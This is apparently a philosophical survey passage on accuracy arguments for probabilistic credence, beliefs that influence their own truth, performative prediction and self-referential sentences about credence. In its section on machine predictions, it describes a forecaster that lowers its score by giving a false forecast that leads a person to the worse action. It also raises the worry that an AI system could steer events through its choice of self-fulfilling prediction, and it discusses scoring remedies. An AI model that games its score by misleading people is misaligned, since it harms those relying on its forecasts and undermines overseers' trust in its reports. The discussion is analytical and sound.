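In 1998, the philosopher James M. Joyce gave another accuracy argument, one that doesn't use expectations. He argued that credences should obey the probability rules because, if they don't, some other credences are more accurate whatever the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the theorem in its modern form. If the measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper, then for every set of credences that breaks the probability rules, there is a set that obeys them and is more accurate in every state. Under the same conditions, no set of credences is more accurate in every state than one that obeys the rules.

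For example, suppose your credences in X and not-X are 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.9. Compare them with 0.85 and 0.15:

| Credences in X and not-X | Inaccuracy if X is true | Inaccuracy if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |

The second pair is better in both columns. But each column compares the two pairs at the same world, and the world might be different if you changed your credences.

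The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which breaking the probability rules makes you more accurate. A mind-reader controls whether X is true. If your credences in X and not-X are exactly 0.8 and 0.1, he makes X true. Otherwise, he makes X false if your credence in X is above 0.5, and true if it is not. At 0.8 and 0.1, your inaccuracy is 0.05. If you move to 0.85 and 0.15, he makes X false and your inaccuracy is 1.445. The best you can do while obeying the probability rules is 0.5 and 0.5, with an inaccuracy of 0.5. The argument for moving to 0.85 and 0.15 has the same flaw as the argument for leaving the oven off, because it compares the options separately for X true and X false, although your choice affects whether X is true.

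Greaves has constructed cases of this kind, and Michael Caie has used similar ones to argue against the rule that credences must be probabilities. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew respond by accepting that the dominance argument covers only cases where adopting a credence does not affect the world. Konek and Levinstein argue that this restriction is needed for acts but not for credences.

### Bets that leave the event alone

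The betting arguments depend on independence at a different point. In them, the price of a dollar ticket on X is the agent's credence in X, which is the ticket's expected payoff only if buying or selling it doesn't affect X. Hájek's bet on falling asleep shows how it can. If he is 0.99 confident of falling asleep tonight, but would have only a 0.3 chance with a million dollars at stake, a million-dollar ticket is worth $300,000 to him, not $990,000.

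Once the agent has agreed to the prices, her loss doesn't depend on whether her opinions and the world are independent. Someone who sells a dollar ticket on X for 80 cents and another on not-X for 10 cents collects 90 cents and must pay out a dollar, whichever is true. The mind-reader responds to her credences and not to her bets, so he can't prevent the loss. The credences that make her most accurate also commit her to a sure loss.

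She can avoid the loss if she knows about the mind-reader and her own credences, because she can then work out that X is true and refuse to sell a ticket on it for 80 cents. But then her credence in X no longer guides what she does, and it is no longer clear that her credence is still 0.8. The betting argument does better than the accuracy argument here, but only for an agent who acts on her credences.

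### How accurate a credence is and how accurate it would be

Propositions about an agent's own credences raise the same problem as the mind-reader, but without the unusual causal interference. Suppose an introspective agent has credence 0.5 in A, an ordinary proposition that her credences do not affect. Let B be the proposition "my credence in A is 0.5", in which she has credence 1. How accurate should she expect the alternative credences of 0.9 in A and 0 in B to be?

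With the world held fixed, B is true, since her credence in A is 0.5. The credence of 0.9 in A has an expected inaccuracy of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, and the credence of 0 in B has an inaccuracy of 1, for a total of 1.41. But if she adopted these credences, her credence in A would be 0.9, so B would be false. Her credence of 0 in B would then have an inaccuracy of 0, and the total would be 0.41.

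Carr argues that philosophers have confused how accurate a credence function is at a world, whoever has it, with how accurate the agent would be if she adopted it. Carr calls rules that use the first quantity nonconsequentialist and rules that use the second consequentialist, because only the second kind take account of what the world would be like if the agent had those credences. Accuracy arguments for the probability rules and for conditioning use the first quantity, but their proponents often defend them by appealing to the second, as when they say that a rational person takes steps to bring about accurate beliefs.

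According to Carr, the first quantity can't be the accuracy that an agent expects to have. If someone knows the value of a quantity, her expectation of it must be that value. The agent in the example knows that if she adopted the credences 0.9 and 0, the 0 would be exactly right, yet the fixed-world calculation gives it an error of 1. The total of 1.41 is the inaccuracy she should expect of another person, Bob, who has credence 0.9 in A and is certain that her credence in A is not 0.5. B is a worldly proposition for Bob, and his opinions about it don't affect whether it is true.

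In this example, both calculations favour the credences she already has, which have an expected inaccuracy of 0.25 either way. For an agent who is unsure of her own credences, they can disagree. Suppose her credence in A is 0.5, but she is only 0.6 sure of this:

| Credences in A and B | World held fixed | If she has them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

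She should keep her doubt if the world is held fixed, but she should be certain if her credences are scored by how accurate she would be after adopting them. Carr shows that rules of the second kind always require an agent to know her own credences, since anyone who doesn't could be more accurate by knowing them and changing nothing else. Carr counts this against such rules. How well people know their own minds is a question for psychology, and rationality shouldn't require anyone to reject in advance the evidence that they know their own minds poorly.

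Rules that hold the world fixed also have a problem. Suppose someone is certain of A and also certain that she doesn't believe A. With the world held fixed, her expected inaccuracy by her own credences is 0. But if being certain of A is enough for believing it, she must be wrong about what she believes. The fixed-world rule then gives a perfect expected score to credences that cannot be perfectly accurate for anyone who has them.

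We can't use the ratio formula to calculate the second quantity for an introspective agent, because she gives probability 0 to having any credences other than the ones she actually has. We get 0.41 by supposing that she adopts the alternative and working out what would then be true, as causal decision theory does.

Carr still prefers to hold the world fixed, because a rational person tries to fit her beliefs to the world rather than change the world to fit them. But Carr thinks this leaves accuracy arguments without a foundation. If the aim were to have accurate beliefs, it shouldn't matter how a credence function scores at worlds where the agent doesn't have it.

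Konek and Levinstein base their argument on an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes butter, the mistake is in her record. On their view, we should judge acts by whether they bring about what we want, and beliefs, like the detective's record, by how well they fit the world. Even if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is good because it is true, not because it made itself true. Konek and Levinstein conclude that an agent should compare credences using her current probabilities, without supposing that she has adopted any of the credences she is comparing.

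This is a good reason not to reward a belief for its effects, but it is less convincing for B. The detective's record and the shopping basket are separate, so we can ask how well a different record would have fitted the same basket. But if part of the record describes the record itself, changing the record would also change what there is to describe.

### Does probability apply only to what we cannot affect?

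Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, draws a broader conclusion by picturing the world as a network of facts, with an arrow from one fact to another if the second depends on the first. You are one point in the network. Facts with a path of arrows leading to you are in your past, and you observe them. Facts you can reach by following arrows from yourself are in your future, and you at least partly control them. Garrabrant calls all other facts space-like separated from you, borrowing a physics term for events too far apart for either to affect the other. Past and future here depend on these arrows rather than on dates, so an ancient event that makes no difference to what you observe counts as separated.

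Garrabrant argues that Bayesian probability is for facts separated from you, meaning those you have not observed and do not affect. You don't need probabilities for what you have observed, because you already know it. The usual justification for the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them could predict better in every world. This assumes that believing something doesn't affect whether it is true, so it fails for facts that you affect. Garrabrant allows one large exception. Many of your future observations also depend on separated facts, and Garrabrant says you should use probabilities for those facts to predict the observations.

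One critic replied that we don't know much of what happened in the past, which is why detectives and historians have work to do. If someone tosses a coin and covers it, the toss is over but you can't tell how it landed. Garrabrant's definition handles this case, because the hidden result doesn't affect what you see. It also lets you divide a partly observed fact into a part you have observed and one that is separated from you.

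But this division isn't always possible, as Garrabrant conceded in the discussion. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and you see ten tosses. The chance affects what you see, so it is in your past, but you don't know it. If seven tosses land heads, conditioning gives a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, that the next one will. This is an ordinary use of Bayesian probability, and no accuracy argument excludes it. The arguments require that your credence not affect the chance, but the chance can still affect your credence, as it must for you to learn about it. Garrabrant's restriction is meant to exclude influence in both directions, which comes close to requiring no correlation.

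In another respect, the restriction is too weak. The student who is falling ill without noticing does not influence her exam result by being gloomy, and the result doesn't influence her, so the definition counts it as separated from her. Yet her credence is extra evidence about the result. If she noticed her gloom and counted it as evidence, her credence might add nothing further. But facts can affect her without her knowing it, so she can't be sure of finding every such influence.

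The critic who mentioned detectives also objected that none of the theorems behind Bayesian probability mention time, and pointed to the physicist Richard Cox, who derived the probability rules from conditions on how degrees of belief should extend ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a different kind of justification from the accuracy and betting arguments. Cox's derivation doesn't compare how well an agent would do with different credences, so the influence of credences on the world doesn't undermine it in the same way. Anyone who accepts Cox's conditions still has a reason to follow the probability rules in their beliefs about things they affect. Garrabrant's argument removes one justification for the rules but doesn't show that they are wrong.

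The critic also suggested that we can handle any influence by including the agent in the model. This is enough to describe the influence. A belief space can include the student's credence along with her exam result, and Bob can use it to calculate how likely she is to pass. But Bob's calculation starts from probabilities for her credences, and she has to settle on a credence herself. She can use a model of how her result depends on her credence to see what would happen at each value, but the model doesn't determine which value is rational.

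The critic added that most of the future, such as when the Sun will engulf the Earth, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Such facts are not "in your future" in Garrabrant's sense, so they aren't counterexamples, but they do limit how much the argument matters. Others in the discussion thought that dependence is common, because people's beliefs about their own confidence or attractiveness affect how they behave and how others treat them.

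Slight influence barely weakens the argument from expected inaccuracy. Suppose that whichever credence Ann adopts, the probability of A will stay within 0.001 of p. If she adopts p, her expected inaccuracy is at most 0.002 greater than with the best credence available. The dominance argument is more fragile, because the advantage it relies on can be very small. In the example without the mind-reader, credences of 0.85 and 0.15 are less inaccurate than 0.8 and 0.1 by only 0.005 in each state, while the inaccuracy of either pair is 1.4 greater if X is false than if it is true. If adopting the better pair made X less likely by 0.004, that pair would have the higher expected inaccuracy.

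## What to believe when the truth depends on what one believes

The student's chance of passing her exam is 0.4 + 0.4x, where x is her credence in passing. Because the chance depends on her credence, she can't settle on a credence just by asking how likely she is to pass. Greaves devised five cases of this kind to test the idea that rational belief aims only at accuracy. In each, the person knows how the facts vary with her credences.

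### Promotion and Leap

In the case called Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice is bad at acting, so she will seem unconfident only if she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

In Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x.

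The expected inaccuracy of a credence x is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², where p is the chance. In Promotion p is 1 − x, so this is

(1 − x)³ + x³ = 1 − 3x + 3x².

This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.25. A credence of 1/2 is also the only one that equals Alice's chance, so it seems right on any view.

In Leap p is x, and the expected inaccuracy is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and largest when x is 1/2. A jumper who is certain of success or certain of failure will be right, so his credence is perfectly accurate. But a jumper with a credence of 1/2 has exactly a 1/2 chance of success, and it is hard to see what he has got wrong. Greaves found both answers appealing.

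### The children in the summerhouse

In the hardest case, Imps, Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. A nearby summerhouse holds n more children, who can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each child in the summerhouse will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. Emily needs a credence that there is a child in front of her and, for each child in the summerhouse, a credence that the child will come out.

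If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, x is 1 and each summerhouse child has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 1/2, which gives an expected inaccuracy of 1/4 per child, or n/4 in total. If she instead has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her, every summerhouse child will come out. She can be certain of this and be right, so her total inaccuracy is 1, all from her false belief about the child in front of her. Denying that child is therefore more accurate in expectation whenever n is greater than 4. Greaves's version has ten summerhouse children, so Emily's expected inaccuracy is 2.5 if she believes the child is there and 1 if she denies it.

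A compromise does not help. If Emily matches her other credences to the chances, her total expected inaccuracy is

(1 − x)² + n(1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + (n − 4)x(2 − x)/4.

As x goes from 0 to 1, the inaccuracy moves steadily from 1 to n/4. With four children it is 1 for every value of x, and with more than four the best value is 0. The threshold of four depends on measuring inaccuracy by squared error, but as Konek and Levinstein point out, for any measure of accuracy there is some case of this kind in which denial improves overall accuracy.

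### Evidence without influence

A person's credence can also be a sign of the truth without affecting it, as in Greaves's case Arrogance. In a simple version, a man wonders whether his colleagues like him. Arrogant people tend to be sure that others like them, and their arrogance puts others off. He never reveals his opinion, so it has no effect on anyone, but it is a symptom of how arrogant he is. Suppose the probability that his colleagues like him, given that his credence is x, is 1 − x. These are the same probabilities as in Promotion, where the credence does influence the outcome.

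Embezzlement is related to Imps in the same way. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. The colleague has already reliably predicted how confident she would be of his guilt. If he predicted x, there was a chance of x that he would scramble some files. If he scrambled them, each of the n statements she now reads in them is as likely to be false as true. If he left them alone, all n statements are true. Given that Charlie's credence in his guilt is x, the probability that each statement is true is therefore 1 − x/2, as it was for each summerhouse child, but her beliefs now can't change what he did to the files.

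### Evidential, causal and deliberational theories

Greaves compares several versions of epistemic decision theory, which treats adopting credences as an act whose only value is the accuracy of those credences. Let c be a person's current credence function, q a credence function she might adopt, and I(q, w) the inaccuracy of q in state w.

Evidential epistemic decision theory recommends the q with the smallest value of

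sum over w of c(w given that she adopts q) × I(q, w).

Causal epistemic decision theory uses hypotheses about how the facts depend on which credences she adopts. For each such hypothesis k, let I(q, k) be the expected inaccuracy of q if k is true and she adopts q. The theory recommends the q with the smallest value of

sum over k of c(k) × I(q, k).

The deliberational version applies Skyrms's account of deliberation to belief by repeating the causal calculation. After each round, what the person now expects to believe may be evidence about which k is true, so she updates c(k) and calculates again. On this theory, she should adopt the credences at which this process settles.

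In Promotion and Leap, the credence both influences the outcome and is evidence about it, so all three theories use the same numbers. In Arrogance, the theories use different numbers. Whether the man's colleagues like him is already settled, so on the causal theory he should adopt whatever probability he currently gives it. But if he adopts 0.3 and notices that he has done so, the probability that they like him becomes 0.7. The deliberational theory includes this change, so he settles only at 1/2, the credence he should adopt from the start on the evidential theory.

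In Embezzlement, the evidential theory tells Charlie to deny her colleague's guilt if there are more than four statements in the files, because people who deny it usually turn out to have reliable files. According to the other two theories, denying it would add an error of 1 and improve nothing. With more than four files or children, the verdicts are:

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
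|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | his current probability | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement | deny the guilt | believe it | believe it |
| Imps | deny the child | deny the child | deny the child |

None of the theories implies that Emily should believe what she sees. Her credence causally affects whether the other children come out, so replacing evidential dependence with causal dependence solves Embezzlement but not her case.

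A rule that holds the world fixed and weights I(q, w) by c(w) does not reward denial. Greaves objects that its verdicts depend on how a theorist divides the possibilities into states. Konek and Levinstein reply that this is true of every version. If someone is certain of X and unsure of Y, her expected inaccuracy is 0 when the states specify only X, and greater than 0 when they specify only Y. Konek and Levinstein think the right states are the finest ones in the model, because only those determine whether each proposition she has a credence in is true.

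### Credences that support themselves

Another approach starts from what Alice and the jumper can know about their own credences. Let f(x) be the probability that a proposition is true if the person adopts credence x in it. A credence x is self-supporting if f(x) = x. Someone with a self-supporting credence can know that she has it and what its effects are, and still have no reason to change it.

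For the student, f(x) is 0.4 + 0.4x, so her self-supporting credence is 2/3. In Promotion it is 1/2, and in Leap every credence supports itself. In Imps the visible child is there whatever Emily believes, so the only self-supporting credence in that child's presence is 1. Given that credence, the only self-supporting credence for each of the other children is 1/2. Requiring self-support therefore gives the answer that the three theories did not give.

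A self-supporting credence exists whenever the probability f(x) varies continuously with the credence x. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since the difference changes continuously, it must equal 0 for some x from 0 to 1, and at that x, f(x) = x. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for credences over several outcomes.

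If raising the credence always raises the probability by a smaller amount, or lowers it, then f(x) − x falls as x rises, and there is only one self-supporting credence. But a person may not converge on it by repeatedly adopting the probability that her current credence produces. The student would, because each step reduces her distance from 2/3 by more than half. But if Alice starts at 0.2, her chance of promotion is 0.8, and if she moves to 0.8, her chance becomes 0.2, so she alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

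When influence is stronger there may be several self-supporting values. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the published probability is x, the actual probability is

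f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these would be correct if published. The values 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, but 0.6 is unstable, and repeated corrections stay there only if they start at exactly 0.6. A published 0.5 produces a probability of 0.476, and further corrections lead down to 0.1. A published 0.7 produces 0.718, and further corrections lead up to 0.9.

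If f has a jump, there may be no self-supporting credence. Konek and Levinstein change Promotion so that Alice's chance of getting the job is 1 if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. No credence then equals the chance it produces. Sentences that refer to their own probability can have the same jump, even when no one reacts to the agent's credence.

Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice is then irrational whatever she believes. They compare her to a woman choosing between two buttons that pay her money. Sensors detect which button she prefers and make the other one pay more. If she has no preference, one still pays more. So whatever her preferences are, she should have different ones. In their view, the fault is in her circumstances, not in the account of rationality.

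### The most accurate credence may not support itself

In Promotion the self-supporting credence is also the most accurate, but this is a coincidence. Suppose that f(x) is 0.9 − 0.5x, so that confidence makes success somewhat less likely. The self-supporting credence is 0.6, since 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The expected inaccuracy is

(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)) = 2x² − 2.3x + 0.9,

which is smallest at x = 0.575. The difference in accuracy is tiny, 0.23875 against 0.24, but the most accurate credence is one that the person knows to be too low, because it gives the proposition a probability of 0.6125.

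We can see why from the two terms on the left. The first measures how far the credence is from the probability it produces, and it is 0 at 0.6. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it falls as the probability moves away from 1/2. A small step away from 0.6 hardly increases the first term, because the square of a small gap is much smaller than the gap itself. The same step reduces the second term roughly in proportion to its size. The agent can therefore lower the sum of the two terms by accepting a small mismatch between its credence and the probability.

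This effect is much larger for the student. Her expected inaccuracy is 0.2x² − 0.4x + 0.4, which is smallest at x = 1. If accuracy were all that mattered, she should be certain that she will pass while knowing that her chance is only 0.8. Her self-supporting credence of 2/3 has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.222, compared with 0.2 for certainty.

Differentiating the expected inaccuracy shows that, at any credence x strictly between 0 and 1 where it is smallest, x − f(x) equals the slope of f multiplied by x − 1/2. The most accurate credence in that range can therefore support itself only if it is 1/2 or if changing it slightly would have almost no influence on f(x). Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for any strictly proper measure that is smooth enough. If one draws f at random from a suitably spread-out range of smooth functions, the best-scoring prediction has probability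 0 of both lying in the interior and supporting itself.

They also simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring prediction and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. When there are only two outcomes and the strength of the influence is limited, a suitable scoring measure can make this gap arbitrarily small, but the same error then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring measure can make the gap arbitrarily small.

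### Judging the state and not the act

Konek and Levinstein answer Greaves with their distinction between judging acts by their results and judging beliefs by their fit with the world. If accuracy were all Emily cared about, then just as she might have reason to read her sister's diary, she would have good reason to take a pill that made her deny that the child was there, but having good reason to take the pill would not make the denial a reasonable belief.

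They compare this with choosing a birthday present. If all that matters is that the present matches what your partner wants, you can buy socks and then give your partner a pill that makes them want socks. A better method is to find out what your partner wants and buy that. It may produce fewer matches, but it produces them by fitting the present to the desire.

On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers, or given her evidence should prefer, some other credences to her own while holding the world fixed. The fixed world includes any effects of her actual credences. So when she knows the relevant chances, the credences that pass this test are the self-supporting ones.

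Suppose that Emily has accepted the bribe. She has credence 0 in the visible child and is certain that all ten others will come out. Calculated with her own credences, her expected inaccuracy is 0, so an ordinary calculation gives no reason to fault them. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called Deference to Chance. If her credences conflict with a chance that she knows, she must use the chance to estimate accuracy. Her evidence makes it certain that the child is there, so she should estimate her own inaccuracy as 1. She should prefer being certain of all eleven children, which would have an inaccuracy of 0. If she actually switched, each of the ten would have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected inaccuracy would rise to 5. On their view, this rise doesn't count in favour of denying that the visible child is there.

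Emily passes the test if she believes what she sees and has credence 1/2 in each of the other propositions. Her expected inaccuracy is then 2.5, but no other credences would lower it if the chances stayed at their present values.

The verdict is intuitive, but much of it comes from Deference to Chance, which already requires Emily to judge her beliefs by what her evidence shows, even where they contradict it. Konek and Levinstein defend the principle because the corrected estimates are expected to be closer to the truth under every chance function she considers possible. They admit that it isn't fully general, because in another version of Imps the children could reward false beliefs about the chances themselves. Emily would then no longer believe in the chance that is supposed to correct her. The reply is therefore more successful at explaining why denying that the child is there is a bad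 belief than at showing that the rules of rational belief follow from the value of accuracy.

In Leap, Konek and Levinstein's test permits every credence, because each one matches the chance it produces. Carr also defends middling credences, using the example of a handstand whose chance of success equals one's confidence. A person could have good evidence, from observing herself or even from a brain scan, that she tends to stay unsure in such situations. The information that her chance will match her credence also favors neither success nor failure, so a neutral credence seems a fair response. And it would be strange for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

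These arguments make it hard to insist that the jumper's credence be 0 or 1. But if every credence is permitted, the test does not help him choose one. Carr proposes that he condition on the fact that his chance of success will match his credence. If his earlier credence in success given that fact was 1/2, his credence should now be 1/2. The answer then depends on his earlier opinions, including what he expected his own credence to be.

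The test can also seem too demanding. Carr imagines that whatever credence you adopt, the chance will be 0.5 higher or lower, except that if you adopt 0.79, the chance will be 0.79. Konek and Levinstein's test then permits only 0.79. Carr uses the case against a different proposal, which scores credences by their distance from the chance, and says that the evidence does not seem to support 0.79. That seems right before you adopt 0.79, but afterward your evidence includes the fact that the chance is 0.79, and no other credence would fit it. You have good reason to give up a credence you know you have if it does not support itself, but much weaker reason to adopt one because it would support itself.

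Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that their account covers which credences people should have, but not how to reach them. In the original version of Promotion, if Alice's credence is 0.3, she should prefer 0.7, which matches her present chance, to 1/2. If she moved to 0.7, she would prefer 0.3. A credence of 1/2 passes the test once she has it, but the preferences the test gives her do not lead her there.

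### Published forecasts

A forecaster who publishes a probability faces the student's problem, with the published number in place of the credence. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public predictions of social events are impossible because people react to them. Herbert Simon and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, credits them with using Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct (and so self-supporting) public prediction exists.

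If no number would be correct once published, a forecaster can keep quiet and believe whatever the evidence supports. The student can't avoid the difficulty this way, because her credence affects her even if she tells nobody.

The theorem also gives forecasters no reason to publish a correct forecast. Suppose the newspaper in the bank-run example wants to minimize its expected squared error. The correct forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, each have an expected squared error of 0.09. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected squared error is only 0.054. The newspaper would therefore do best by exaggerating, which would also make a run more likely.

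*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome changes abruptly with the forecast. If the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. No single forecast is correct, but it is correct to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision. Alice could likewise have a stable credence that she will get the promotion if she seems confident, and another if she doesn't. But she would still need a credence about whether she will seem confident, and the original problem would arise again for that credence.

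### Predictions by machines

Machine learning researchers call the same structure performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and deploy it, which changes the data that the next model must fit. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that the other model's use would produce. For probability forecasts with a strictly proper score, the stable predictions are the self-supporting ones. With f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x, the stable prediction is 0.6 and the optimal one is 0.575.

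The way developers train a system can therefore affect which answer it gives. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a training method leads to self-supporting predictions if it holds the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the prediction, then measures those probabilities again. Konek and Levinstein likewise compare credences in a fixed world. A method that instead searches for the best score after counting the prediction's influence favours predictions that make the world more predictable.

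Conditional forecasts can also create an incentive to mislead. Boeken and colleagues describe someone choosing between two actions, one with a 0.5 chance of success and one with 0.25. She takes whichever the forecast favours. An honest forecast leads her to the better action and gives the forecaster an expected squared error of 0.25. Reporting 0.2 for the better action and 0.25 for the other leads her to the worse one and lowers the expected error to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because she doesn't take the better action.

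*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against one another. With two, each receives her own score minus the other's. Steering the decision towards the more predictable action then gains neither forecaster anything, because it improves both scores, but a forecaster still gains by being more accurate than the other. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the estimated gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, leaving out the unpredictability of the outcome. For f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x, this moves the best answer from 0.575 to 0.6. However, estimating the gap takes at least two outcomes under the same conditions, which may not be available for a decision such as whether to jump a chasm, since a person may jump only once.

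Neither remedy chooses between several self-supporting answers. Heitzig worries that an AI system could steer events by choosing which one to give, and proposes that it instead report a range selected by a fixed rule. The rule starts with the probability of the event if the system gives no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the range so far, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. If a bank run has probability 0.3 without a forecast, and the reaction to a range always lies between the reactions to its two ends, the system would report the range from 0.1 to 0.3.

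That range omits 0.9, which would also come true if published. Heitzig therefore offers a second version that must include every self-supporting number. For the jumper in Leap, this version would give the whole range from 0 to 1.

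## Sentences that refer to their own probability

Alice has no self-supporting credence if her boss will promote her exactly when her credence in the promotion is below 1/2. A sentence can put Ann in the same position without any outside influence. Let Q be the sentence

"My credence in Q is not at least 1/2."

Let Q be the sentence "Ann's credence in Q is less than 1/2". If her credence in Q is 0.7, Q is false, so her credence is too high. If it is 0.3, Q is true, so her credence is too low. Q has probability 1 if her credence is below 1/2 and probability 0 otherwise, so no credence she could have matches the probability Q would then have. Q resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", but refers to Ann's credence instead of truth.

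Campbell-Moore argues that theorists cannot avoid Q by dismissing it as a trick of wording, because a language that can express some ordinary claims about credences also contains Q.

### How a language comes to contain Q

Some claims about credences generalise over sentences, such as the claim that Ann gives credence 1 to every logical truth, or that she is certain that Bob is unsure of something. A theorist cannot express these claims just by attaching "Ann's credence is 1 that" to one sentence at a time. The language needs names for its own sentences and a predicate for credences that applies to those names. Logicians use numbers as the names, assigning one to every sentence and formula by a fixed code, so that arithmetic can describe how sentences are built.

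A method due to Kurt Gödel now produces Q in four steps:

1. Let F(n) be the formula "my credence in the sentence with number n is not at least 1/2".
2. Let s(m) be the number of the sentence we get by taking the formula with number m and putting m in place of its variable. Arithmetic can express s, because a computer could calculate it.
3. The formula F(s(m)) has a number of its own. Call it d.
4. Put d in place of m. The result is the sentence F(s(d)), and by the definition of s, s(d) is the number of this very sentence.

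So arithmetic proves that F(s(d)) is true if and only if Ann's credence in F(s(d)) is less than 1/2. F(s(d)) is the sentence Q.

The predicate for credences may have to be a new symbol added to arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, a 2026 paper on inductive logic, shows that no arithmetical formula defines a probability function that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which a theorem of Alfred Tarski rules out. No new symbol is needed for an agent whose credences a computer can calculate, because arithmetic can describe the output of any program and so already contains a sentence like Q about that agent.

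A model built from sets of states need not contain Q. In a belief space, Q would have to be a set E such that

E = {w : t(w)(E) < 1/2},

and nothing guarantees that there is one. If Ann is introspective in every state, there is none. States in which she has the same credences would all be in E or all be outside it, so she would always be certain whether E was true. In a state inside E, her credence in E would be 1, which is not below 1/2. In a state outside E, it would be 0, which is.

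Samet's two-state agent is not introspective, and her model contains an event that occurs exactly when her credence in it is below 1/2. That event is rain, which occurs in only one of the two states.

### Why no credence in Q will do

Campbell-Moore proves that no credence in Q is possible for an agent who meets two conditions. The first is that her credences obey the probability rules and she has credence 1 in every sentence provable in arithmetic, so she gives equal credence to sentences that are provably equivalent. The second is that she is certain, and right, about whether her credence in any given sentence is at least 1/2.

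Q is equivalent to the claim that her credence in Q is not at least 1/2. Suppose her credence in Q is at least 1/2. By introspection she is certain that it is, so her credence in Q is 0, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that her credence in Q is not at least 1/2. By introspection she is certain of this, so her credence in Q is 1, which is again a contradiction.

Requiring much weaker self-knowledge leads to the same trouble. If Ann obeys the probability rules and has credence x in Q, then x is also her credence that her credence in Q is below 1/2. If x is below 1/2, that claim is true, but she gives it a probability below 1/2. If x is at least 1/2, the claim is false, and she gives its negation a probability of 1 − x, which is at most 1/2. So she can never be more than 1/2 confident of the right answer to whether her credence in Q is below 1/2.

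Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction about ideally rational credence, which may differ from a person's actual credence, without any principle of introspection. Schechter assumes that the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is always 0. This seems almost undeniable, and it follows from the simplest version of Dorst's Trust. Now let L be the sentence "The rational credence in L is 0". By the assumption, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0. Both halves of that sentence are equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is also 0. This is what L states, so we have proved L. But the rational credence in something we have proved is surely not 0.

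The last step assumes that a rational person gives some credence to the principle used in the proof. She could avoid the contradiction by giving the principle no credence in the case of L, but then she would be obeying a principle while being certain that it fails.

### Accuracy and incoherent credences

Sentences like Q led Michael Caie to the more radical conclusion that rational credences sometimes break the probability rules. In one of his arguments, as Campbell-Moore presents it, he measures how accurate Ann would be if she adopted various credences in Q and not-Q.

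Suppose she obeys the probability rules, with credence x in Q and 1 − x in not-Q. If x is at least 1/2, Q is false and her inaccuracy is x² + x² = 2x², which is at least 0.5. If x is below 1/2, Q is true and her inaccuracy is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. Her lowest possible inaccuracy is therefore 0.5, which she gets by having credence 1/2 in both. If she instead breaks the rules by having credence 1/2 in Q and 1 in not-Q, Q is false and her credence in not-Q adds no inaccuracy, so her total is 0.25. No other credences do better, because her inaccuracy about Q alone is always at least 0.25.

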